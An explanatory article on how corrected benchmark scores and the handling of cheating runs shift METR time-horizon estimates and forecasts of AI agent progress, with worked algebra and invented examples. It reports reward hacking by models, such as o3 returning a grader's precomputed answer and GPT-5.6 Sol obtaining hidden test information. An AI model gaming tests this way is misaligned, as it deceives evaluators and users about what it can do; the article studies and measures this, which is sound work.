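# How corrected benchmark scores change estimates of AI agent progress

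## How benchmark scores become trend lines and forecasts

Researchers track the progress of artificial intelligence largely with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, each with a rule for deciding whether a system has completed it. Many forecasts about AI start from benchmark results. A forecaster plots the scores of successive models against their release dates, fits a line and extends it to a level of capability that matters for the economy or for safety. The forecast is the date when the line reaches that level, so any error in the scores affects it. Researchers often find such errors only in a benchmark audit, a later check of the tasks, tests, runs or analysis that can change published scores. How much an audit should change a forecast depends on which scores it corrects and by how much. Following a single result from the first step to the last shows why.

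An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, such as a command line and a file editor, so that it can carry out a task over many steps. The scaffold is the program that gives the model its tools and returns their results. A run is one attempt by an agent at one task. In a typical task, the agent has to work out from a few examples how to convert data files from one format to another, and write a short program that does it. The agent opens the files, writes the program, tests it and submits it. Software called an automated grader then scores the submission, and a threshold turns the score into a pass or a fail.

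The agent attempts each task in the benchmark several times. An analyst combines the passes and fails into one number for the model. Plotting these numbers for successive models against their release dates gives a trend line. A forecaster extends the line to a capability level chosen in advance and reads off the date.

An agent can pass a task without doing the work. In a cheating run, the agent scores well by exploiting the environment or breaking the task's rules. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, also calls this reward hacking. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a harmless case involving OpenAI's model o3. The task was to write a fast routine for a graphics processor, and the grader compared the routine's output with a known correct answer and measured how long it ran. o3's code found and returned the answer that the grader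 had already computed instead of doing the calculation, so it appeared to finish almost instantly. A grader that checks only the answer and the running time would record this as an outstanding result.

### METR's time horizon

A success rate is hard to interpret on its own because it depends on how difficult the tasks are. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced a more interpretable scale based on the time a skilled person needs to do the same work. METR published the paper in March 2025 and has since revised it. Its main measure is the 50% time horizon, which is the task length, in skilled-human working time, at which a fitted curve predicts that the agent will succeed half the time. The 80% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted success rate is 80%.

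A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the task, not how long the agent works alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

The March 2025 suite (TH1) has 170 tasks. Sixty-six are single steps in a software developer's work that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script. Another 97 are software tasks that take between one minute and 30 hours, and the other seven are machine-learning research problems that take eight hours each. To time the tasks, METR hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity with about five years of experience on average. They made over 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. METR's researchers estimated the times for 21 tasks that had no human attempt.

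The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times people took in successful attempts. If one person takes 30 minutes and another takes 120, the geometric mean is √(30 × 120) = 60 minutes, while the ordinary average is 75. Using the geometric mean and leaving out failed attempts are both conventions. In a January 2026 METR note on the limits of the method, one of the paper's main authors estimates that the ordinary average would make task times about 25% longer. He considers the choices reasonable and thinks consistency matters most.

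The agents then attempt the same tasks, about eight times each in the paper and six times each in METR's later practice. Many tasks are scored only as pass or fail. Others are scored on a continuous scale, with a pass mark that represents human performance. For most of the longer software tasks, the pass mark is the target score that the human participants were also trying to reach. Automated and manual checks identify runs that may involve cheating, and human reviewers decide the scores of those runs before the results go into the analysis.

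For each agent, the analysis fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs between 0 and 1:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the predicted probability of success and t is the human time for the task. Fitting the curve sets h and β so that it matches the agent's passes and fails as closely as possible. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and p is exactly one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. With a large β, the agent passes nearly all tasks shorter than its horizon and fails nearly all longer ones.

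The formula is easier to use in terms of odds, the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. With natural logarithms it becomes

p / (1 − p) = (h / t)^β

The 80% horizon follows directly. A success probability of 0.8 means odds of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. Setting (h / t)^β = 4 and solving for t gives

t = h · (1/4)^(1/β)

Take an invented agent with h = 120 minutes and β = 0.86. Its 80% horizon is 120 × (1/4)^(1/0.86), or about 24 minutes, a fifth of its 50% horizon. That ratio is realistic, since Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. The same curve gives a prediction for a task of any length:

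| Human time for the task | Odds of success | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 24 minutes | 4.0 | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 3.3 | 77% |
| 2 hours | 1.0 | 50% |
| 8 hours | 0.30 | 23% |
| 32 hours | 0.09 | 8% |

These are averages over tasks of a given length, and results on individual tasks vary a lot. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

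The curve has only two parameters, so the 80% horizon is not measured independently. Suppose a new model improves on very long tasks and stays the same on short ones. The best-fitting curve becomes flatter, and the calculated 80% horizon can fall even though the model has not become worse at any task. METR's January 2026 note acknowledges this and says a more flexible curve would be better, but the suite has too few tasks to support many more parameters.

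Each model's horizon is also uncertain. In the same note, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR obtains such intervals by bootstrapping, which means repeating the calculation on many random resamples of the data and measuring how much the result varies.

### The trend line and the milestone

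Kwa and colleagues then plotted the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line. A straight line on this scale means that the horizon grows by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. The horizon doubles when log₂ h rises by one, so the doubling time is the number of days the line takes to rise by one unit, or 1 divided by its slope.

The paper's two end points give a rough check on the doubling time. GPT-2, from February 2019, had a horizon of about 2 seconds, and o3, from April 2025, had one of about 110 minutes (6,600 seconds). That is a 3,300-fold increase, or 11.7 doublings, in 74 months, which is one doubling every 6.3 months. The regression through all the frontier models gives a slightly slower rate of one doubling every 207 days (about seven months), with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. At that rate, horizons grow about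 3.4-fold a year. The 80% horizons doubled at almost the same pace, every 204 days.

The estimated doubling time depends on which models the fit includes. With only models from 2024, the paper's estimate drops to 143 days, though that figure is based on few models. METR's later estimates are also shorter than seven months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

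Fitting a straight line on a logarithmic scale assumes that progress is exponential. METR compared this assumption with two alternatives for models released between early 2019 and March 2025: growth by a constant amount each year, and growth that speeds up towards infinity at a fixed date. The exponential fitted much better than either. METR also rejects a curve that levels off, because the data showed no slowing and small differences in the early part of such a curve lead to very different ceilings. These are good reasons to describe past progress as exponential, but they give less support to extending the trend for several more years.

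The paper's milestone is a 50% time horizon of one month, which the researchers set at 167 working hours. They chose it partly because new employees begin to be productive after roughly that long, so an agent at this level might be able to pick up the background knowledge a job requires. A horizon of 167 hours is 10,020 minutes, about 91 times o3's 110 minutes, or 6.5 doublings. If each doubling takes 207 days, the trend reaches the milestone about 1,350 days after April 2025, at the end of 2028. If each takes 143 days, it reaches the milestone after about 930 days, in November 2027.

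The paper's central estimate is later, in mid-2029. One reason is that the forecast follows the long-run line, and o3 lies above it. Whether o3 was a lucky outlier or an early sign of faster growth matters to the forecast, but a single point is not enough to tell. The paper's 80% interval starts in mid-2028, but the introduction puts its end in mid-2031 and the discussion puts it in mid-2030. The second date fits better with the width of about two years given elsewhere in the paper.

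That interval covers measurement noise and some choices of method, but not the possibility that the trend changes or that results on these tasks fail to carry over to ordinary work. Kwa and colleagues attribute most of their uncertainty to those two possibilities. Growth could speed up if AI systems take over part of AI research, or slow down if developers can no longer expand computing power as quickly. The tasks are also tidier than most jobs because they are scored automatically, a single mistake rarely has serious consequences, and the agent seldom has to deal with anyone else.

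### SWE-bench Verified

Most benchmarks report the percentage of tasks solved rather than a time. The best-known example for coding agents is SWE-bench. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) took 2,294 problems from 12 popular open-source Python projects. Each is a real issue, usually a bug report or feature request, that the project's developers had already resolved. The agent receives the issue's description and the project's code, and must edit the code without seeing the tests used for grading. The edited code must pass two sets of tests, one that failed before the developers' fix and one that checks that everything else still works. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented a subset of 500 problems that software developers had screened for vague descriptions and unfair tests. Audits later found further faults, and OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the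 benchmark, as its *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains.

A percentage score cannot keep doubling, because its maximum is 100. It also doesn't measure how long the solved problems would take a person. Kwa and colleagues could calculate time horizons from SWE-bench Verified only because human annotators had estimated how long each fix would take.

### Where errors can enter

A run can pass because the agent cheated, or fail because the computers running it broke down. The task may be impossible as written, or its instructions may omit something the grader checks. The test may reject correct work or accept wrong work. Human times are another source of error. ErnestScribbler (2026) points out in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* that METR's analysis treats them as exactly known, even where they come from a few attempts or from an estimate. The curve fit can contain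 a calculation mistake, or the curve can have the wrong shape for the data. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) questions the logistic formula's assumption that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a person.

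## Errors that shift the trend line and errors that tilt it

An audit can move the whole trend line up or down, and it can change the line's slope. The effects on a forecast are very different, and a little algebra separates them. METR's trend is a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

log₂ h = a + b·t

Here h is the time horizon, t is the release date in days, a is the height of the line on day zero, and b is the number of doublings per day. The doubling time is D = 1/b. The line reaches a milestone with horizon M on day

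t = D · (log₂ M − a)

A level error multiplies every model's measured capability by about the same factor, which changes the trend line's intercept, a, but not its slope, b. A slope error affects older and newer models differently, so it changes b, the estimated rate of progress. Many real errors change both.

### The same factor for every model

Suppose faulty scoring inflates every horizon by a factor k. Multiplying h by k adds log₂ k to its logarithm, so the fitted line becomes

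log₂ (k·h) = (a + log₂ k) + b·t

The slope b is the same as before, and so is D. But the line is too high by log₂ k, which is the number of doublings the error is worth, and each doubling takes D days. The inflated line therefore reaches every milestone too early by

D · log₂ k

Correcting the error delays each projected milestone by that many days, whether it is one year away or ten. The table gives the delay for doubling times that roughly span METR's estimates.

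| Inflation factor k | D = 90 days | D = 120 days | D = 210 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 29 | 39 | 68 |
| 1.5 | 53 | 70 | 123 |
| 2 | 90 | 120 | 210 |
| 4 | 180 | 240 | 420 |
| 10 | 299 | 399 | 698 |

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a forum post that reanalyses the data, provides a check on the formula. It calculates one 80% horizon for a task of average difficulty for its length and another for a task drawn at random from all tasks of that length. For Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the results are 21.1 minutes and 0.8 minutes, a factor of 26, or 4.7 doublings. With the post's doubling time of 4.3 months, the formula gives a delay of about 20 months. In the post's own forecasts, switching to the lower figure moves a one-month horizon from February 2029 to October 2030 and a 125-year horizon from December 2032 to August 2034, which is 20 months in both cases. In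 their replies, METR researchers dispute the size of the gap, arguing that METR's method already comes close to the random-task definition. The example confirms the arithmetic, but it doesn't establish that METR's 80% horizons are wrong by a factor of 26.

### Whether constant factors matter

People often defend trend forecasts by saying that constant factors hardly matter when growth is exponential. The first version of METR's time-horizon paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), claims that even if its measurements are off by a factor of 10, the trend still predicts that within a decade agents will complete a large fraction of software tasks that take people days or weeks. At that version's doubling time of 212 days, a tenfold error delays the predicted date by about 700 days, which a ten-year forecast can accommodate.

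The paper also compares the two kinds of error. Starting from a horizon of 39 minutes for OpenAI's o1 and a doubling time of 218 days, the trend reaches a one-month horizon 4.8 years after o1's release. Halving o1's horizon would delay this by 0.6 years, and doubling the doubling time would delay it by 4.8 years.

So the claim is right about the rate, because a constant factor doesn't change it. It holds for dates only when the doubling time D is short or the inflation factor k is small. An inflation factor of 1.25 with a 90-day doubling time delays a milestone by a month, while a factor of 4 with a 210-day doubling time delays it by 14 months. A seven-month delay makes little difference to a forecast for five years from now, but it doubles the wait for something the trend would have reached in seven months. When a developer is deciding whether its current model has already crossed a safety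 threshold, the whole factor k matters, because the decision depends on the level rather than the rate of progress.

If growth is speeding up, a constant factor delays the forecast dates by less, because later doublings are shorter. In the forum post's accelerating (quadratic) version of the trend, the change of definition delays the one-month horizon by 11 months and the 125-year horizon by 10 months, compared with 20 months under steady growth.

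Growth can also be clearly exponential while its rate remains uncertain. *Think Fast* (2026), which measures time horizons for models that answer without writing out their reasoning, calls its absolute estimates noisy but its exponential trend robust. Yet in one of its checks, adding longer tasks that require several turns shortened the doubling time by around 50 days, to 319 days, with an interval of 155 to 612 days, which is wide enough to produce very different forecasts.

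### Corrections that differ between models

METR fits its trend by least squares, which means choosing the line with the smallest total of squared vertical distances from the points. If y is a model's log₂ horizon and t̄ is the average release date, the slope of that line is

b = Σ(t − t̄)·y / Σ(t − t̄)²

where each sum runs over all the models. Now suppose an audit adds a correction δ to each model's y. The corrections are in doublings, so halving a horizon gives δ = −1 and cutting it by a fifth gives δ = log₂ 0.8, or about −0.32. Replacing y with y + δ and subtracting the old slope leaves

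Δb = Σ(t − t̄)·δ / Σ(t − t̄)²

If δ is the same for every model, as in a level error, it factors out of the sum, leaving Σ(t − t̄), which is zero because deviations from an average cancel out. For the same reason, subtracting the average correction from every δ doesn't change Δb. Only the part of a correction that varies with release date changes the slope. An audit may halve some models' scores and leave others alone, but if the affected models are spread evenly around the average date, the slope stays the same.

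The formula also weights each correction by t − t̄, the model's release date minus the average release date. A correction to a model released near the average date hardly affects the slope, while corrections to the oldest and newest models affect it most. Lowering a new model's score makes the line flatter, and lowering an old model's score makes it steeper.

Medical statisticians face the same problem in clinical trials, where treatment takes the place of release date. Nab, Groenwold and colleagues (2019), in *Measurement error in continuous endpoints in randomised trials*, simulated a trial in which iron supplements raise the level of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, by 6.9 grams per litre. Random measurement error made individual estimates less precise but left their average at about 6.9. When the measurements also ran 5% too high for everyone, the average estimate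 rose slightly, to 7.2. When they ran 5% too high only in the group taking iron, it rose to 13.3, because 5% of a normal haemoglobin level is about 6 grams per litre, nearly as much as the real benefit.

Inflating every reading by the same factor would have added a fixed amount to each one on METR's logarithmic scale, which would have shifted the trend line without changing its slope.

### Three invented audits

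In an invented example, five models are released 120 days apart, each with twice the horizon of the one before. The fitted line reaches a 64-hour horizon on day 960. One audit halves every horizon, another halves only the newest model's, and a third halves those of the two oldest models.

| | Before audit | All halved | Only newest halved | Two oldest halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 15 min | 7.5 min | 15 min | 7.5 min |
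| Day 120 | 30 min | 15 min | 30 min | 15 min |
| Day 240 | 60 min | 30 min | 60 min | 60 min |
| Day 360 | 120 min | 60 min | 120 min | 120 min |
| Day 480 | 240 min | 120 min | 120 min | 240 min |
| Doubling time | 120 days | 120 days | 150 days | 92 days |
| Line reaches 64 hours | Day 960 | Day 1,080 | Day 1,170 | Day 831 |

The average release date is day 240, and Σ(t − t̄)² is 144,000. When only the newest model's result changes, the formula gives Δb = 240 × (−1) / 144,000, or −1/600. The slope falls from 1/120 to 1/150 of a doubling per day.

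Halving only the newest model's horizon tilts the trend line and delays the 64-hour milestone by 210 days. Halving all five horizons shifts the line and delays every milestone by 120 days. The two corrections delay an eight-hour milestone equally, but the delay from a tilt grows with distance, so correcting only the newest model delays any later milestone more.

Lowering the two oldest models' scores makes progress look faster. The doubling time drops to 92 days and the trend line reaches the milestone 129 days earlier, even though no score went up. The corrected line starts lower but climbs more steeply, overtaking the original around day 400. METR's January 2026 revision of its task suite lowered its estimates for older models in this way.

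Each model has less influence on the trend when there are more of them. With ten models at the same spacing, halving the newest model's score would lengthen the doubling time from 120 to only 127 days. Forecasters often prefer trends fitted to the last year or two because they reflect current methods, but these trends include fewer models, so a mistake in a single recent score affects them most.

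A long period also limits the effect of errors in the oldest models' horizons. METR argued in a January 2026 note on the method's limits that it doesn't matter whether GPT-2's horizon was 0.5 seconds or 3 seconds, because the slope is much the same. Horizons grew several thousandfold over the period, so a sixfold uncertainty about one model is comparatively small. A line through only GPT-2 and o3, the two end points of the paper's trend, would give a doubling time of 5.4 months if GPT-2's horizon was 0.5 seconds and 6.7 months if it was 3 seconds. The models released in between reduce that difference in the full fit.

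### Inflation that grows over time

Errors can affect more than a few models. If newer models cheat more often or find more loopholes in the tests, inflation rises gradually with release date. For example, if the measured doubling time is 120 days and the inflation factor rises steadily from 1.0 to 1.4 over a year, the corrected doubling time is about 143 days.

A 120-day doubling time means 365 / 120 = 3.04 doublings a year. The growth in inflation accounts for log₂ 1.4 = 0.49 of them. Real horizons therefore doubled 2.56 times, and the true doubling time is 365 / 2.56, or about 143 days. Over the year, measured horizons grew 8.2-fold and real ones 5.9-fold.

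The correction delays forecast dates by more than a constant factor of 1.4 would, even though 1.4 is its final size. The uncorrected trend reaches a milestone six doublings above the newest model's measured horizon in 720 days. After the correction, the milestone is 6.49 doublings away and each doubling takes 143 days, for a total of about 926 days. This is a delay of nearly seven months, while a constant factor of 1.4 would have delayed the milestone by only 58 days.

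The same growth in inflation distorts a slow trend more than a fast one, because it makes up a larger share of the measured progress. If the measured doubling time were 210 days, the same rise from 1.0 to 1.4 over one year would mean the true doubling time was 291 days. A more gradual rise distorts the trend less. If the rise took three years instead of one, a measured doubling time of 120 days would correspond to a true one of about 127 days.

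### Faulty tasks can tilt the line too

A fault in the tasks can tilt the trend line even though all models attempt the same tasks. If every human time were double its true value, the line would only shift. But if only the long tasks have inflated times, the line gets steeper. An old model fails those tasks whatever length METR assigns to them, so its horizon hardly moves, while a new model passes some of them and its horizon rises.

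Most of the longer tasks have no human attempts behind their times, so a systematic mistake in estimating them could misstate how much progress accelerated in 2025. METR's January note credits this concern to a colleague, Tom Cunningham. In the revised suite, METR has human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Even without a systematic mistake, the largest of a set of noisy estimates tend to be too large, which probably raises the horizons of the strongest models, as METR (2026) points out in a March post on modelling assumptions.

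The note's author still expects the long-run doubling time to hold up, because task lengths span a factor of about 10,000, or 13.3 doublings. The delay arithmetic supports him. If length estimates for the longest tasks are too high by a factor of two relative to the shortest, and the error builds up evenly in between, the true range is 12.3 doublings. A measured doubling time of 207 days would then become 224. But Cunningham's concern is about the recent trend, where the same error would have a larger effect. If the factor of two entered within a single year of releases, a measured doubling time of 120 days would become 179.

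Even an identical change in scoring can affect models differently. In METR's success curve, the odds that a model passes a task are (h / t)^β, where h is the model's horizon and t now means the time a human needs for the task. Suppose an audit halves those odds for every model on every task. Each horizon then falls to (1/2)^(1/β) of its old value, which is 45% for β = 0.86 but 31% for β = 0.6. Models with flatter curves lose more, and if those are mostly the newer models, the trend line tilts. In a March post, METR found that a single β shared by all models predicted unseen results best. With a shared β, halving the odds would lower every horizon by the same proportion, which would shift the trend line without tilting it.

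In their reanalysis, Fithian and his co-author Drew Nguyen also found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Within the 2-to-30-minute range, a small change in pass rates can also move a horizon a long way, so a correction that changes every model's number of passes equally may shift their horizons by very different numbers of doublings. Their analysis doesn't challenge the exponential growth itself, and their fit doesn't use release dates.

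### What resampling leaves out

METR computes its confidence intervals with a bootstrap (10,000 samples in the original paper) that randomly draws task families, then tasks within them, then runs of those tasks. The intervals therefore reflect uncertainty from which tasks happened to be in the suite and which runs happened to succeed.

Some of that luck affects all models together. Kwa and colleagues explain that a sample with unusually easy tasks raises every model's horizon, so the errors in different horizons are highly correlated. They are therefore more confident in the slope than in any single horizon. Shared luck in the choice of tasks is largely a level error, so the slope can be fairly precise even when the individual horizons are not.

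A bootstrap confidence interval doesn't account for an error common to all the tasks, because every sample contains it. If a model's true horizon is 60 minutes and every human time in the suite is double the correct value, the measured horizon is 120 minutes. The bootstrap resamples the same mistimed tasks, so its results cluster around 120. If they vary by a factor of 1.5 in each direction, the interval runs from 80 to 180 minutes and excludes the true value. Adding more tasks with the same error would narrow the interval but keep it centered around 120 minutes.

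Kwa and colleagues tested how inaccurate human times would affect their forecast. They multiplied each task's length by a separate random factor, based on how much people's times varied. Independent errors partly cancel across a large suite, so the test can't detect a bias that is shared across tasks or one that grows with task length. Detecting those biases requires outside information, such as new timings by people who haven't seen the old ones.

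Errors that vary over time can make an interval almost worthless. *Effects of differential measurement error in self-reported diet* simulated lifestyle trials in which people misreport what they eat. When the misreporting differed over time, between treatment groups, or both, intervals that should have contained the true effect 95% of the time contained it only 0.6% to 89.8% of the time, depending on the pattern of error. Similarly, if cheating becomes more common with each new model, a capability trend could have a narrow interval around the wrong doubling time.

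## Counting cheating runs as failures, as successes or not at all

An evaluator can count a successful cheating run as a failure (strict scoring), count it as a success (lenient scoring), or discard it and fit the curve to the remaining runs. METR's standard rule is strict scoring. For a model that METR tested in June 2026, strict scoring gave a time horizon of about 11 hours and lenient scoring gave more than 270 hours.

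A failed attempt to cheat counts as a failure under both rules, so strict and lenient scores differ only when cheating succeeds. METR rescores a run only when the cheating is unambiguous, so a run that succeeds through a doubtful shortcut still counts as a success under strict scoring.

### What each treatment assumes

A time horizon should measure whether an agent can do the work. In a cheating run, the agent skips the work or gives up on it, so the result doesn't show whether it could have succeeded honestly. Each way of counting the run therefore relies on an assumption about what the agent could have done.

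Suppose an agent attempts a task n times, passes honestly s times and cheats successfully c times. If honest work would have succeeded in a fraction q of the cheating runs, the agent's honest success rate is

(s + q·c) / n

Strict scoring sets q to 0 and lenient scoring sets it to 1. Discarding the cheating runs gives s / (n − c), which is the same as setting q to the success rate in the honest runs. For an invented agent with twelve runs, of which three are honest passes, three are honest failures and six are cheating runs, the results are far apart:

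| Treatment | Assumed q | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0 | 3 of 12, or 25% |
| Discarded | 0.5 | 3 of 6, or 50% |
| Lenient | 1 | 9 of 12, or 75% |

The twelve results alone can't show which rate is right, because that depends on why the agent cheated. If it cheats only after an honest attempt has failed, q is close to 0 and strict scoring is about right. If it takes a shortcut as soon as it notices one, strict scoring understates its ability. This is clearest on short tasks. An agent that nearly always passes five-minute tasks would almost certainly have passed the one it cheated on, but strict scoring records a failure.

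Counting cheating runs as failures still makes practical sense, because someone who asks for a working program and gets one that passes the tests without working has not received what they asked for. The resulting score measures what the agent delivered within the rules, which is a lower bound on what it could have delivered.

Lenient scoring, which counts cheating runs as successes, can overstate an agent's abilities because task lengths are based on how long people take to do the work honestly. If a task takes a person 16 hours but contains a loophole that takes one hour to find and use, an agent that exploits the loophole has shown that it can do a one-hour job but gets credit for a 16-hour task. The result is more useful as an upper bound, for example when an evaluator wants to know whether a model could be dangerous if its scores are interpreted generously.

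Discarding cheating runs gives an accurate success rate only if the agent, without cheating, would have succeeded in those runs as often as in its honest ones. Suppose an agent solves a task honestly in six of twelve runs, and gets stuck and cheats successfully in the other six. Discarding the cheating runs leaves only the six honest passes, for a success rate of 100%. Counting the cheating runs as successes also gives 100%, while counting them as failures gives the correct 50%.

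Discarding cheating runs can also remove a task altogether, if an agent cheats in all six of its runs on that task. This affects long tasks most, because agents are more likely to get stuck on them and the suite has few of them. For a strong model, long tasks also determine where the success rate falls to 50%. Without them, the fitted curve extrapolates from shorter tasks, which the model mostly passes.

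### How 14 runs lowered a horizon by more than a quarter

METR's November 2025 evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, shows that a few runs can change an estimate. METR searched 385 runs of its longer tasks with an automated monitor that it had checked against known cases of cheating. The monitor flagged 27 runs. Human reviewers judged that 14 of them were real cheating and rescored them as failures.

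Those 14 runs were about 4% of the total. Rescoring them lowered the 50% time horizon by 28%, from about 3 hours 48 minutes to about 2 hours 45 minutes. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval fell further, from 10 hours to 6 hours.

The difference between 4% and 28% comes from how the logistic curve is fitted. When every run has equal weight, the best-fitting curve predicts the same total number of passes as the agent achieved. If 14 passes become failures, the predicted total has to fall by 14, mainly through a shorter horizon. A shorter horizon hardly changes the predictions for very short tasks, which the agent passes nearly every time. Most of the drop therefore has to come from longer tasks, and the horizon has to shorten a lot to produce it.

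The table shows this for an invented suite with equal numbers of runs at six task lengths. It uses the same curve as the earlier examples, with the steepness β fixed at 0.86.

| Human time for the task | Predicted success, horizon 3h48m | Predicted success, horizon 2h45m | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 98.3% | 97.8% | 0.5 |
| 8 minutes | 94.7% | 93.1% | 1.6 |
| 30 minutes | 85.1% | 81.2% | 3.9 |
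| 2 hours | 63.5% | 56.8% | 6.7 |
| 8 hours | 34.5% | 28.5% | 6.0 |
| 24 hours | 17.0% | 13.4% | 3.6 |

The average fall is 3.7 percentage points, or about 14 of 385 runs, so rescoring 14 runs in this suite would account for the whole drop in the horizon. The close match is partly luck, since METR's tasks have a different spread of lengths and METR weights some tasks more than others.

A short formula gives nearly the same answer. If β stays fixed and the change is small,

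change in ln h ≈ −(number of passes rescored) / (β · Σp(1 − p))

where the sum runs over all the runs. The term p(1 − p) is largest, at 0.25, when the agent has an even chance of passing, and close to zero when success or failure is nearly certain. It averages 0.132 in the invented suite, so the change is −14 / (0.86 × 385 × 0.132), or −0.32, which means a fall of 27%. A smaller β makes the fall larger.

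The reviewers' decisions matter for the same reason. If all 27 flagged runs had originally counted as passes and the reviewers had rejected them all, the horizon in the invented suite would have fallen to about two hours. METR considers the 14 cases clear enough to disqualify, and the difference didn't affect its conclusions about risk. As a further check, it counted the cheating runs as successes and removed seven tasks that appeared faulty. The horizon rose to about 5 hours 15 minutes, with an interval of 2 to 17.4 hours.

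Under strict scoring, removing the seven tasks raised the estimate from METR's headline figure of 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes, a factor of 1.28. Applying that factor to the lenient estimate of 3 hours 48 minutes gives 4 hours 53 minutes, which is 22 minutes less than the estimate with both changes made. The two choices interact because both change the data used to fit the same curve, so an analyst can't multiply corrections that were measured separately.

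### GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol

The gap between the treatments became much larger in 2026. METR added OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to its public tracker on 10 April. Its horizon was reportedly about 5.7 hours under strict scoring and 13 hours under lenient scoring. These figures come second-hand from Smith's *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, an article labelled as AI-generated that cites an unnamed observer. The article also wrongly describes the time horizon as the length of time a model can work on its own. The two figures are useful for comparison but are weaker evidence than METR's own reports.

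If the reported scores are correct, the way cheating runs are counted changes which model appears to be ahead. Smith gives Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of roughly 12 hours, about twice GPT-5.4's strict score and slightly below its lenient one. The lenient comparison would be fair only if Claude Opus 4.6's cheating runs also counted as successes.

In June, METR (2026) reported on GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, before its public release. It detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had tested with its usual scaffold. In some runs, the model obtained information about the tests or the expected answer that should have stayed hidden. METR calculated the horizon in all three ways:

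| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Discarding the cheating runs left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, which made the resulting interval much wider. Its upper end, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work and nearly 900 times its lower end. Under strict scoring, the upper end is eight times the lower.

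METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. The figure that counts cheating runs as successes is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its task suite, and the one that counts them as failures depends heavily on which cheating runs METR detected and how it treated them. METR concluded from other evidence that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, as it did the one on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, though METR says the reviews didn't change its conclusions.

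Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours, the estimate when cheating runs count as failures, puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, while 270 hours, the estimate when they count as successes, is nearly seven weeks of full-time human work. Only the higher estimate makes the model look like a break in the trend rather than an ordinary new model.

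In the invented six-length suite, the estimate depends on what the model could have done honestly. For the horizon to rise from 11.3 to 270 hours, the model must cheat successfully in about 20% of runs. The table gives the horizon if the model would have succeeded honestly in a fraction q of those runs, with β again fixed at 0.86.

| Fraction q that honest work would have passed | 50% time horizon |
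|---|---|
| 0 | 11.3 hours |
| 0.25 | 19 hours |
| 0.5 | 34 hours |
| 0.75 | 72 hours |
| 1 | 270 hours |

These results show why the lenient figure deserves little weight as a central estimate. Even if GPT-5.6 Sol could have solved half of the tasks honestly, its horizon would be 34 hours, three times the strict figure and an eighth of the lenient one. Most of the 270 hours comes from counting the last quarter of the cheating runs as successes. These results are not estimates of the model's ability, because METR's suite is different and q probably varies with task length.

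### The widening ratio

Dividing each lenient horizon by the strict one gives the factor by which counting cheating runs as successes raises a model's score. The last column shows the percentage of runs in the invented suite that would have to be successful cheating runs to produce that factor.

| Model | Strict | Lenient | Ratio | Ratio in doublings | Cheating runs needed in the invented suite |
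|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | 2h45m | 3h48m | 1.4 | 0.5 | 4% |
| GPT-5.4, April 2026 (second-hand) | 5.7 hours | 13 hours | 2.3 | 1.2 | 9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | 11.3 hours | over 270 hours | at least 24 | at least 4.6 | 20% |

A constant ratio would make the choice of scoring a level error, but a ratio that grows this fast affects the slope as well. METR published its results for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol 219 days apart. A line through only those two models gives

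- strict: log₂(11.3 / 2.75) = 2.04 doublings, or one every 107 days
- lenient: log₂(270 / 3.8) = 6.15 doublings, or one every 36 days

Growth in the ratio accounts for about 4.1 of the 6.15 doublings under lenient scoring. Lenient scoring makes progress look three times as fast mainly because it counts many more cheating runs as successes for the newer model than for the older one.

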